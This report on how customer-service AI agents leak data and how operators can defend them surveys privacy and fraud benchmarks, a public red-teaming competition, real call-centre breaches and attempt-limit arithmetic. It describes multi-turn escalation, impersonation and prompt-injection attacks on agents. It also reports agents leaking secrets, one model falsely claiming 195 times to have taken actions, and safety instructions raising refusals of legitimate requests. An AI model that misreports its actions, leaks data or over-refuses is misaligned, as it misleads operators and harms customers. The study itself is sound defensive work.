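An agent can leak under ordinary questioning, with no attacker involved. *MAGPIE* (Juneja, Albalak and colleagues, 2025) tested this with text agents in 158 scenarios, such as research teams dividing a limited supply of computer chips. Each agent represents one party and knows some private facts, such as how far its team could extend a deadline. Its instructions identify the private facts and warn of a penalty for revealing them. The agents talk in a group chat until they agree or reach ten rounds.

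In one version, the agents shared what they were free to share and did not ask about each other's information. In the other, their instructions encouraged them to question each other and promised a reward for extracting private figures. The researchers also asked each model for a private fact directly, outside any negotiation. They counted a leak in the group chat only if the exact private value appeared there.

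| Model | One direct question | Negotiation, others asked nothing | Negotiation, others asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5.7% | 16.0% | 59.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 21.6% | 27.4% | 50.5% |
| Mistral Large | 31.4% | 22.7% | 50.7% |
| Llama 3 70B | 82.5% | 28.8% | 60.0% |

GPT-4o seldom revealed a secret when asked directly, but it leaked in 59.9% of cases when other agents questioned it during a negotiation. An operator who tests an agent only by asking for a secret outright could badly underestimate what it reveals in a longer conversation. Llama, by contrast, leaked most often when someone simply asked.

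The questions may explain only part of the increase. The promised reward made the agents push unusually hard to extract figures, and the instructions for the quieter version still permitted questions. A conversation of up to ten rounds also gives an agent more chances to leak information than a single question.

The parties in these scenarios also needed to share some of the private facts to reach a good agreement. In tasks where the agents leaked no more than 10% of those facts, they reached agreement only 10.8% of the time. A bank is in an easier position because an unverified caller has no legitimate business that depends on a customer's record. The agent can withhold all of it and still do its job.

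In October 2025, Juneja, Pasupulati and colleagues (2025), in *MAGPIE*, a revised edition with 200 tasks and newer models, also counted hints. GPT-5 had explicit instructions about what to keep private. It revealed 5.0% of the private facts fully and another 20.0% partially, through hints or incomplete details. For Gemini 2.5 Pro the figures were 10.2% and 40.5%. About four-fifths of the leaks from both models were therefore partial, and a filter that searches for the exact value could miss them. (The abstract gives a total of 35.1% for GPT-5 under explicit instructions, but the results table assigns that figure to agents without them.)

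### Requests that sound relevant

The agents in MAGPIE were trying to reach an agreement, but Gomaa and colleagues tested text assistants against an outside agent that was trying to obtain private data. The assistant works for someone who wants to plan a trip, buy a home or choose insurance, and it can read that person's emails, calendar and financial records. The outside agent plays a service provider that offers suitable options and mixes in requests for private data, each with a reason connected to the task.

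On a bank's telephone line the roles are reversed, and the company's agent has the records while the attacker poses as a customer. In both cases, an agent with private data is talking to an outsider whose reasons it may be unable to check.

The benchmark contains 611 privacy attacks, and its headline success range of 37% to 88% combines two sets of results. All seven models faced the travel attacks, with success rates from 27.6% against Gemini 2.5 Flash to 88.5% against GPT-5. Only four models faced the attacks in all three domains, with success rates from 37.9% against Gemini 2.5 Flash to 84.7% against GPT-5.

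A simple allow-or-deny rule fails because a fact may be proper to share in one form and improper in another. An estate agent needs to know that a buyer wants a guest room for family visits, but not that her parents come every month from Vancouver. A rule that allows the assistant to discuss visitors can expose the details about her parents, while a rule that forbids the subject may leave the buyer without a guest room. In one conversation, the attacker asked about outdoor equipment for a supposed safety assessment. Confirming that the customer owned climbing and diving gear would have been enough, but the assistant gave the dates, prices and shop for each purchase.

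Facts leaked more often when they were closer to the task. When Claude Sonnet 4 was arranging insurance, attacks on useful facts that it should have shared only in general terms succeeded 94.1% of the time. The rate was 83.2% for private facts on a related subject and 57.7% for facts unrelated to insurance. Attacks seeking medical details succeeded 96.2% of the time in insurance conversations and 50.0% of the time when the assistant was helping someone buy a home.

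An operator can avoid leaving this judgement to the model by having the tool return only the general version, as with the parcel lookup described earlier. This works best for predictable questions. An adviser helping a customer choose insurance needs more detail, and the right amount depends on what the customer wants.

Across the three domains, attempts to get Claude Sonnet 4 to take harmful actions, such as cancelling an existing policy or sending a fraudulent email, succeeded 10.7% of the time, while attacks on privacy succeeded 72.9% of the time. An operator therefore can't assume that an agent that is cautious about actions will also be careful with information.

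Choosing a less capable model would not reliably protect data. Gomaa and colleagues conclude that stronger models leak more, and GPT-5 fits that pattern, since it completed 96.6% of the required parts of its plans across the three domains and had the highest leak rate. But o3-mini completed only 74.3% and still leaked in 60.4% of attacks.

### Impostors and claims the agent cannot check

He and colleagues gave attackers more time and a false identity. Their benchmark has 320 tasks, half in Chinese and half in English, in which GPT-5.4 plays an impostor who can influence somebody's personal assistant only by texting it. The impostor might claim to be a relative in hospital. The assistant can use payment apps, contacts and a password manager.

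The attack success rate is the share of tasks in which the assistant made an unauthorized transfer or leaked credentials. Software determines this from the record of the assistant's actions, so the rate does not depend on another model's judgement. The rate is at best an indirect guide for a voice agent that only answers questions, because it combines leaks with unauthorized actions and would not count a mere hint.

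Attackers breached all eleven models on the Chinese tasks. Their success rate ranged from 16.9% (27 of 160 tasks) against GPT-6 to 84.3% against Qwen3-8B, a small model. The researchers tested ten of the models in English, where the rates ranged from 38.8% to 94.4% and several models ranked differently than they had in Chinese.

| Model | Chinese tasks | English tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 | 16.9% | Not tested |
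| GPT-5.4 | 18.1% | 43.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 35.0% | 40.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 | 52.5% | 38.8% |
| Seed 2.0 | 79.4% | 94.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 84.3% | 90.0% |

He and colleagues designed the two sets of tasks separately, with different apps and social customs, so language alone may not account for the change. Even so, a bank that serves callers in Greek and English should test its agent in both. GPT-6's low score may not hold in English.

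The tasks have four levels of difficulty. At the two easier levels, the assistant can check the impostor's story, for example by calling the relative. At the third, nobody answers and searches find nothing. At the fourth, accomplices answer and confirm the story. The impostor's success rate rose sharply at the third level in both languages. For Qwen3-8B on the Chinese tasks, it rose from 72.5% at the easiest level to 94.9% at the hardest.

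He and colleagues take the jump as confirmation that the ability to verify a claim is the main defence. But at the same level, the impostor also knew far more about the victim, including medical records and past transactions, and the attack plan grew from at most three steps to between five and eight. The experiment cannot separate these effects.

The assistants also rarely checked claims, verifying an average of about 14.5% of those they could have on the Chinese tasks. DeepSeek-v4 checked the most, at 31.6%, but attackers still breached it in 75.0% of tasks. GPT-6 checked only 13.8%, so its resistance seems to come from general caution. This is another reason to enforce caller verification in code on a telephone line.

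Adding safety instructions to the system prompt cut GPT-5.4's breach rate on the Chinese tasks from 18.1% to 0.6%, but it also raised the share of legitimate requests the model refused in a separate test from 45.0% to 55.0%. When the impostor also used prompt injection, the breach rate rose to 45.0%.

He and colleagues trained a version of Qwen3-8B against an attacking model that revised its plans between rounds. They rewarded the Qwen model for sound decisions at each turn, such as checking a claim. After training, it refused only 5.0% of legitimate requests, which makes it much more usable than GPT-5.4 with its extra instructions. Attackers still succeeded in 38.8% of the Chinese tasks, down from 84.3% before training.

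### Whether gradual escalation helps

Researchers disagree about whether building up gradually makes a model easier to persuade or simply gives the attacker more attempts. Most of the evidence comes from text jailbreaks, where success means producing harmful content rather than leaking information.

The strongest evidence for a real effect is in *SoK* (2026), a review of multi-turn jailbreaks that includes its own experiments. On four models, it compares asking once, repeating a refused request with slight changes, and building up to the request over a conversation of similar length. Repetition did about as well as asking once, while gradual escalation did better on every model, which suggests that extra attempts alone don't explain the difference. The comparison is weaker evidence that escalation beats trying something substantially different each time, because slight rewordings of a refused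 request may all fail for the same reason.

Zhang and colleagues compared five multi-turn methods under the same limits on turns and retries, and some lost much of their advantage. Changing the model that judged success also changed the results substantially. These findings are reasons to distrust the size of the gains reported in other studies, because a high success rate depends partly on how many tries the researchers allowed and how they defined success.

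*APort Vault* (2026) tested text agents that can make payments and found that having several turns helped attackers almost entirely in one kind of attack, which relied on forged receipts. These attempts led to an unpermitted transfer in 1 of 2,184 single-turn cases and 112 of 2,183 multi-turn cases. Attempts that relied on a claim of authority succeeded in 5 of 18,885 single-turn cases and only 13 of 17,666 multi-turn cases. An average over all the attacks would therefore overstate how much conversation weakens the agent against other kinds of attack.

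These figures come from three of the benchmark's five difficulty levels. At the highest level, the operator instructed the model in the system prompt to use the payment tool, and 51.6% of the multi-turn cases ended in a transfer on the first turn. With that instruction in place, the attacker did not need to build up to the request in those cases.

The fraud tests by He and colleagues also bear on the dispute, though less directly. Attack plans written by people succeeded against Qwen3-8B 84.3% of the time, compared with at most 31.3% for plans written by language models. The researchers attribute this partly to the model-written plans not escalating gradually. But those plans also contained demands for unrealistic sums and references to made-up facts, so escalation may have contributed little to the difference.

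Escalation may affect how much an attacker gets more than whether they succeed. Adding prompt injection raised the breach rate for Qwen3-8B slightly, from 84.3% to 86.2%, but cut the average loss per task from ¥3,536 to ¥891. According to He and colleagues, the injected instructions interrupted the series of growing requests, and the assistant either paid a small amount quickly or refused.

The results are compatible if gradual escalation greatly helps some attacks and does little for most. None of them covers leaks over the telephone, and the dispute leaves out how earlier answers can help a caller extract more information. A caller who learns that a manager is on leave can ask a better next question, whether or not the agent has become easier to persuade. Experiments that score only the final outcome miss this. In *APort Vault*, attempts classed as reconnaissance led to no transfers in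 either form, but they would have received the same score even if they had extracted useful information.

An operator can act before the dispute is settled. Limiting failed attempts makes repetition less useful, though its usefulness also depends on what a caller gains from each new try. To catch gradual escalation, a check has to cover more than the latest request.

### Judging the whole conversation

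The simplest conversation-level check is ordinary code that keeps a running record of the call. It can store whether the caller has passed verification, which details they have offered, what the agent has refused and what it has already disclosed. In the help-desk example, the code could block directory lookups after the agent refused the reset, until the caller passed verification. The operator can also use the record to limit the total amount the agent discloses during a call.

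The record of an agent's actions should come from its tools, not from the agent's own account. On the Chinese tasks, He and colleagues counted 195 times that Claude Opus 4.6 falsely claimed to have taken an action. Agents in the benchmark sometimes claimed to have called the police without using any tool. A voice agent may likewise say it has reported a suspicious caller when it has not.

A trained model might recognise patterns that programmers did not foresee and warn the operator before harm occurs. In *Vishing-Tactics-Bench*, Lee, Sul and colleagues (2026) tested this idea on voice phishing, in which fraudsters telephone people, rather than voice agents, to obtain information or money.

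The benchmark contains 5,645 synthetic Chinese calls. Language models labelled each of the fraudster's utterances with a tactic, such as building trust, applying pressure or gathering information. At every turn, a forecasting model estimates how likely the call is to reach a particular harm soon:

h(t, k) = P(harm begins by turn t + k | the call so far, no harm yet)

If h(2, 3) is 0.4, there is a 40% chance that the harm will begin by the fifth turn. Lee and colleagues forecast two harms separately. The fraudster tried to obtain personal or financial details in 85.8% of the calls and directed the victim to move money in 6.4%.

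One of the strongest forecasters was a fairly small language model trained on the dialogue. Given one call that would reach a demand for money and one that would not, it rated the first as riskier 92% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. For attempts to obtain details, the figure was 98%.

The researchers then measured how early the warnings came, with the false-alarm rate held to 10%. In 40 test calls, the fraudster asked first for information and later for money. The model warned at least one turn before the demand for money in 70% of these calls. Adding automatically predicted tactic labels raised this to 75%, a difference of only two calls. The fraudster averaged only 6.3 turns per call, so even a good forecast left little time.

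A company has one advantage over a human victim because it controls the agent's tools and can hold back the agent's reply. A warning that arrives with the improper request may therefore still be in time. A person on the telephone has to notice the warning, believe it and resist the fraudster.

Before an operator could use such a forecast, callers who probe an agent would need to follow recognisable patterns, as fraudsters do with people. But these callers may have no reason to build trust or apply pressure. In the *VAmoS Bench* results, agents did well against callers who claimed authority and much worse against callers who simply asked which detail was wrong. The forecaster would also have to distinguish improper requests for information from proper ones. Most people who call a bank want information from it, whereas a stranger who asks a person for their card number is already suspicious.

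Lee and colleagues also assume that an earlier system has identified the call as fraudulent. They count a warning as a false alarm when the fraudulent call never reaches the harm in question. Their test contains no legitimate calls, so the false-alarm rate for honest callers is unknown.

The invented bank described earlier has 20 attackers among its 10,000 daily callers. If the forecaster caught 75% of the attackers and wrongly flagged 10% of everyone else, it would raise 15 correct alarms and 998 false ones a day, so only about 1.5% of the alarms would concern an attacker. The bank could not reasonably hang up on all the flagged callers or transfer them to staff, but it could require each to enter a new one-time code before the agent opened any more records. This would delay an honest customer by perhaps a minute.

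## When an attacker keeps trying, changes route or gives up

Suppose a voice agent's guardrails stop 95% of attempts to obtain a customer's address. A caller who keeps calling back has about a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 independent attempts. The caller can also try a clerk or the company's website, or give up because the address isn't worth the trouble.

### How small chances add up

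Let *p* be the chance that one attempt succeeds, so that 1 − *p* is the chance that it fails. If the attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't change the chances of the next, all *n* of them fail with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

| Chance per attempt | 5 attempts | 20 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 2.0% | 9.5% |
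| 1% | 4.9% | 18.2% | 63.4% |
| 5% | 22.6% | 64.2% | 99.4% |

Real attempts are seldom fully independent. Suppose tests across many accounts find that an agent gives away the customer's address on 5% of calls. The leaks may be random, with the same chance on every call. Or the agent may leak the address every time on the one account in 20 where a clerk typed it into a free-text note, and never on the others. A former partner who calls 20 times about one customer has a 64% chance of getting the address if the leaks are random, but only 5% if they come from notes, because calling again doesn't help when the account has no such note. A fraudster who will take anyone's address and calls once about each of 20 customers has a 64% chance in either case.

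The formula also understates the risk when callers learn from each failure, and overstates it when the operator starts to block them. It doesn't fit PIN guessing either, because a caller has no reason to repeat a wrong guess. Ten thousand different guesses at a four-digit PIN are certain to include the right one, but the formula gives a 63% chance of success.

### What zero successes can show

In the Aegis tests, authentication bypass and privacy leakage never succeeded under query-limited access. Li and colleagues describe 50 attempts at each goal for each model. A tester who sees 50 failures in a row can ask how high the true success rate could be before such a run became implausible. By the usual 95% standard, the limit is the rate at which 50 failures would happen only one time in twenty:

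(1 − *p*)⁵⁰ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 5.8%

At that rate, an attacker who made 20 independent calls would have about a 70% chance of at least one success. The true rate may be far lower, even zero, but the 50 attempts alone can't establish that. Testers would need about 300 failed attempts in a row to bring the limit down to 1%, and about 3,000 to reach 0.1%.

The number of attempts is uncertain, because some of the published rates don't fit 50 attempts. All seven rates for authentication bypass under direct access would fit 250 attempts per model. If the zero rates also came from 250 attempts, the limit would fall to 1.2%, and the risk over 20 calls would be at most 21%. But GPT-4o's 9.5% rate for privilege escalation doesn't fit 250 attempts either, so 5.8% is the safer limit to use.

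Both limits apply only to attackers like the simulated one. A more skilled attacker has a different *p*, and a weaker attacker's failures, however many, don't limit how high that *p* could be.

If a software gate keeps the record out of the model's context, an attacker can't talk the model into revealing an address, however many times they call. That is a better reason to believe the leak rate is zero than test conversations alone, which would take thousands of calls to give the same confidence. The gate works only if its code has no faults, but an engineer can check that directly by trying every account tool without a valid login.

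### Attempts needed in a public competition

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a competition that gives an idea of what happens when many people keep trying. The company Gray Swan AI held it in March and April 2025, with the UK AI Security Institute as a sponsor. Nearly 2,000 people attacked text agents built on 22 models, in 44 simulated settings with clear rules and simulated tools. They made about 1.8 million attempts, and over 62,000 of them, or about one in 29, led an agent to break its rules. Participants repeatedly got every model to break every rule they targeted.

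A typical attacker may need more or fewer than the average of 29 attempts. Some of the $171,800 in prizes rewarded the number of successes, so participants had a reason to reuse an approach that worked. Other participants may have tried for days and won nothing.

The competition's official attack success rate divides successes by sessions instead of attempts. It was 27.1% for instructions hidden in material the agent read, but 5.7% for attacks typed directly into the chat. A telephone caller has only the direct route. For direct attempts to obtain confidential information, the rate was 7.8%. At that rate, an attacker would have an 80% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 independent sessions.

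These figures apply only loosely to a bank's telephone line. The models are now old, and participants received immediate feedback on each attempt. One of the most common successful strategies relied on typed formatting that a caller can't easily reproduce in speech. In *VAmoS Bench*, the agents resisted the spoken prompt injection in every call that received a verdict.

The organisers then selected 4,700 successful attacks and ran them against 19 models, including some that had not taken part. With a single query, the models broke between 20% and 60% of the targeted rules. Within 10 to 100 queries, most models had broken nearly all of them. These figures assume an attacker who already has a collection of attacks that have worked, so someone starting without them should need longer.

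Attacks that beat the more resistant models also tended to work on the weaker ones, and models from the same developer shared weaknesses. An attacker can therefore practise on another company's agent, or on a private copy of a similar one, and call the bank only once they have an attack that works. The bank's count of failed attacks would not include these practice attempts.

### When an attacker stops

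Most attackers have a limit to their patience. A simple stopping rule, with invented numbers, shows what sets it. Suppose a successful leak is worth 200 to the attacker, and each attempt costs 4 in time, preparation and the risk of getting caught. The attacker makes another attempt only if its expected value exceeds its cost:

200 × estimated chance of success > 4

At first the attacker estimates a 1 in 10 chance that an attempt will succeed. Each failure lowers the estimate, which is 1/(10 + *k*) after *k* failures. It falls to 5% after 10 failures and to 2% after 40. The expected gain from the next attempt is then 200 × 0.02 = 4, which equals its cost, so the attacker stops.

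If the estimates are right, the chance that all 40 attempts fail is

9/10 × 10/11 × 11/12 × … × 48/49 = 9/49 ≈ 18%

Each numerator after the first cancels the denominator before it, leaving 9/49, so the attacker has an 82% chance of succeeding before giving up. If the cost doubles to 8, the attacker gives up after 15 failures, and the chance of succeeding before then falls to 62.5%.

| Cost per attempt | Failures before stopping | Chance of success | Expected profit |
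|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 40 | 82% | about 101 |
| 8 | 15 | 62.5% | about 52 |
| 20 or more | never starts | 0% | 0 |

The higher cost reduces the chance of success by less than a quarter but halves the expected profit. At a cost of 20, the attacker doesn't call at all, even though a tenth of their attempts would still succeed. They also don't call at the original cost of 4 if their first estimate is 1%, because an attempt is then worth only 2. An imperfect defence can therefore deter attackers, as long as they don't expect to profit from trying to beat it.

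An operator can also reduce what a successful attack is worth. If an agent can reveal only a delivery date, worth 30 to the attacker, even an attempt with a 10% chance of success returns 3 on average, less than the 4 it costs.

The rule depends on what the attacker believes. If code has closed the route but the attacker still thinks it has a 10% chance of working, they will make 40 useless attempts at a total cost of 160, and the operator will have to answer them. A bank could save both sides the trouble by saying publicly that its agent cannot open an account before verification. But an attacker who gets a hint, such as that only the postcode was wrong, will raise their estimate and keep trying.

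People who want money may follow something like this rule, but a former partner looking for a customer's new address may not. The address may matter more to them than any difficulty or risk a bank could reasonably impose. Deterrence therefore does little to protect that customer, and the bank has to rely on the software gate.

### Choosing between routes

An attacker with several routes can compare the expected return on each. This is the value of success times the probability of success, divided by the resources an attempt takes. The attacker starts with the route that has the highest expected return, lowers the estimate for that route after every failure, and switches when another route has a higher estimate.

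Suppose the same attacker can also call a human clerk. Each attempt costs 20, because it takes more preparation and the clerk may become suspicious, but the chance of success starts at 1 in 5 and falls to 1/(5 + *k*) after *k* failures.

| Situation | Return on the voice agent | Return on the clerk | Next attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 5.0 | 2.0 | Voice agent |
| 16 failures with the agent | 1.9 | 2.0 | Clerk |
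| 1 more failure, with the clerk | 1.9 | 1.7 | Voice agent |
| 40 failures with the agent, 5 with the clerk | 1.0 | 1.0 | None |

A return of 1.0 means that an attempt is worth only what it costs. An attacker who keeps trying until neither route is worth another attempt has a 92% chance of success. If the bank closes the agent's route and the attacker knows it, they go straight to the clerk and still have a 56% chance. To deter them altogether, the bank must also raise the cost of an attempt on the clerk from 20 to 40.

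The example treats the routes as separate, so a failure on one doesn't change the estimate for the other. In practice, what a caller learns on one route can help on another. A caller may learn from the voice agent which department handles lost phones, and then sound more convincing to the clerk.

### Better routes outside the call

Odido, a Dutch telecom company, lost its customers' data through a human employee. Odido says the attack took place on February 5 and 6, 2026, and was carried out by a criminal group called ShinyHunters. According to a police reconstruction reported in IamExpat's *Odido breach* (2026), a man phoned the company several times, posing as an IT colleague with an urgent problem. He eventually persuaded a customer service employee to sign in on a copy of an internal page, which gave the group the employee's password and verification code.

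The caller used so many internal terms that the employee believed he was a colleague, and the two thanked each other before hanging up, according to Blik op Nieuws' *Politie laat stem horen van verdachte in onderzoek naar hack Odido*. A voice expert working for the police concluded that the voice was human, not AI-generated. Attackers breached other companies in similar ways, including Google, Cisco, Charter and RingCentral, according to Whittaker (2026) in *How a phone call allowed a hacker to steal millions of people's personal data*.

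At Odido, that one login gave access to the records of 6.2 million customers. The company later said about 6.39 million people were affected, including former customers, according to ID.nl's *Politie laat stem verdachte Odido-hack horen in Opsporing Verzocht*. Odido refused to pay a ransom of €1 million, and the group published the data. A voice agent limited to the verified caller's account could not have exposed records on that scale. The same limit would help with staff, since most need only the record of the customer they are serving.

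The breach also makes other companies' voice agents easier to deceive. Have I Been Pwned's *Odido Data Breach* lists names, addresses, birth dates, bank account numbers and customer service notes among the published data. Many companies ask for some of these details to verify callers. The Dutch police warn in *Odido added to Checkyourhack* that criminals can use the data to pose convincingly as Odido employees. Criminals could also call a bank and pose as Odido's customers, and those who have the right answers wouldn't need 40 attempts.

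An attacker may not need to talk to anyone to get the data. CreditNirvana, an Indian platform, uses AI agents to call people about overdue debts. Infobae's *Una plataforma india de cobro de deudas con IA dejó expuestos datos* (2026) reports that independent researcher Eaton Zveare found two security flaws in the platform that exposed 6.6 million accounts and about 315,000 recorded calls. Some accounts included identity documents and full credit reports.

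The two flaws described in *AI Debt Collection Flaws* (David, 2026) were ordinary ones. A secret key had been left in a web page's public code, and a login service failed to confirm who was signing in. The key gave access to the recordings and to the controls for the AI agents, so an intruder could have managed the agents without having to persuade them. The company fixed both flaws on June 2, 2026, three days after Zveare reported them to India's computer emergency team. Neither account reports evidence that anyone else had exploited the flaws.

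An attacker who got one record per five-minute call would need about 63 years of continuous calling to collect 6.6 million records through conversation, even if every call succeeded. The database is worth far more than any single call, so attacking it can offer the best return even if the chance of getting in is small.

Recordings and transcripts contain what customers said to pass verification and what the agent told them afterwards. The verification check that protects the live record doesn't protect these copies. Infosecurity Magazine's *Over 10m Conversations Exposed in AI Call Center Hack* describes an earlier breach in the Middle East, in which attackers collected over 10.2 million interactions through a call-centre platform's management dashboard. A researcher writing for ExpressVPN found 3.7 million chat logs, recordings and call transcripts in three databases without passwords. The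 files he sampled all referred to Sears Home Services, an American repair company. Operators can limit this risk by keeping fewer recordings, deleting them sooner and cutting the verification part out of the ones they keep.

Attackers can also exploit other functions attached to an agent. *Hacking AI customer service agents* (Ayoub and De Ceukelaire, 2026), written for Intigriti, a company that runs programmes paying researchers to find security flaws, reports tests on customer service chatbots. Many chatbots can email customers a transcript of the chat, and the researchers used one such function to send a fraudulent message from a company's own support address. Some chatbots also followed emailed instructions without properly checking the sender, and disclosed a customer's data to someone else. The researchers earned more than $50,000 in rewards for their findings within a few weekends.

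The article names few of the affected companies and gives no count of the chatbots that resisted, so it can't show how common these flaws are. INCIBE's official notice, *CVE-2026-16774* (2026), describes a related fault in a chatbot add-on for WordPress websites. The add-on's email function had no permission check or usage limit, so anyone could send messages from the website's domain. Voice agents that text or email callers need both protections on those functions. The operator should send messages only to the contact details on file and treat replies as unverified until the customer signs in.

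### Raising the cost of an attempt

In the stopping example, a limit of five attempts would cut the attacker's chance of success from 82% to 36%, because the chance that all five fail is 9/10 × 10/11 × … × 13/14 = 9/14. Doubling the cost reduced the chance of success by less. The limit works only if the system counts an account's attempts across all calls and channels.

In tests by Ayoub and De Ceukelaire, one chat agent limited guesses at a verification code, but the researchers got three more because the agent didn't recognise that they were still asking about the same account. Where such a limit holds, they suggest, an attacker can turn to the company's automated phone line, which may not count the earlier guesses, and call back for more. In one case, they took over an account by trying every possible value of a four-digit detail. With three guesses per call and no shared count, that takes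 at most 3,334 calls. With a limit of ten guesses across all channels, the chance of success would have been 0.1%.

The count should therefore be tied to the customer's internal record, because a caller can change the name, number or email address they give. An operator that uses different suppliers for chat and telephone may have to build this shared count itself.

Alerts work differently because they let the customer stop an attack before the limit does. After a failed verification, the bank can notify the customer through their registered phone or banking app. If each failed attempt has a chance *d* of leading the customer to report it, and the bank then blocks the attacker, the chance that a determined attacker succeeds first is

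*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*) × *d*)

If each attempt has a 5% chance of success and each failure has a 20% chance of leading to a block, an attacker who keeps trying has a 0.05 / 0.24, or about 21%, chance of succeeding before being blocked. Without the alert, someone who never gave up would eventually succeed. If half of all failures led to a block, the chance would fall below 10%.

Customers will pay less attention to alerts if most are about their own typing errors. The bank could wait for a second failure before sending one, or describe what happened clearly enough for the customer to recognise their own call. An alert doesn't help if the attacker can see the customer's phone, as someone who lives with the customer might.

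Charging for calls also raises the attacker's cost, but honest customers have to pay too. In the invented bank with 10,000 calls a day and 20 attackers, a charge of 1 per call would take 9,980 from honest customers each day. It would raise the attacker's cost only from 4 to 5, so they would stop after 30 failures instead of 40. The charge would have to be 16 to keep them from starting. Longer waits after each failure target attackers better, because callers who pass at the first attempt never notice them.

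Li and colleagues recommend limiting how often callers can make requests and monitoring conversations so that risky ones pass to a human operator. A transfer can keep an honest customer from getting stuck. But in the routes example the clerk was easier to persuade than the agent, and Odido's attackers succeeded through a member of staff. If the clerk restarts verification, the attacker gets a new set of attempts on a route that is more likely to work.

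A safe transfer keeps the restrictions in place. The clerk sees how many times the caller has failed verification, and the clerk's software keeps the account locked until the caller passes. If the caller can't, the clerk can hang up and call the number on file, provided nobody has changed it recently. The clerk shouldn't be able to skip the check because a caller sounds distressed or claims to be a colleague. Some genuine customers will be distressed, so staff need an approved way to help them, such as freezing a card without revealing anything about the account.

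### Locking out the real customer

The stricter the limit, the more often it stops honest people. In the earlier speech recognition example, 7.8% of customers fail their first attempt at a PIN. If failures were independent, only about 5 of 10,000 customers would fail three times in a row (0.078³). But if all the failures come from the 15.6% of customers whose accent or phone line makes the recogniser fail half the time, 195 of 10,000 would fail three times and be locked out, even though the average is still 7.8%. An operator who estimates lockouts from the average alone could miss most of them, and the same customers would have trouble every time they called.

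An attacker may lock a customer out on purpose, either out of spite or to stop the customer from reacting while a fraud is under way. A lockout may also help the attacker get in if the check for restoring access is easier to pass than the original one. For example, an attacker who can't guess a one-time code might deliberately use up the attempts to reach a clerk who asks for a birth date instead.

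Blocking only the method that failed is safer than blocking the whole account. After too many wrong PINs by telephone, the bank can stop accepting PINs there but let the customer keep using the banking app. A customer who has signed in to the app can then restore telephone access without answering the agent's questions. Someone with neither the app nor the registered phone will have to visit a branch or wait for a letter, but the bank should still let them report a stolen card in the meantime.
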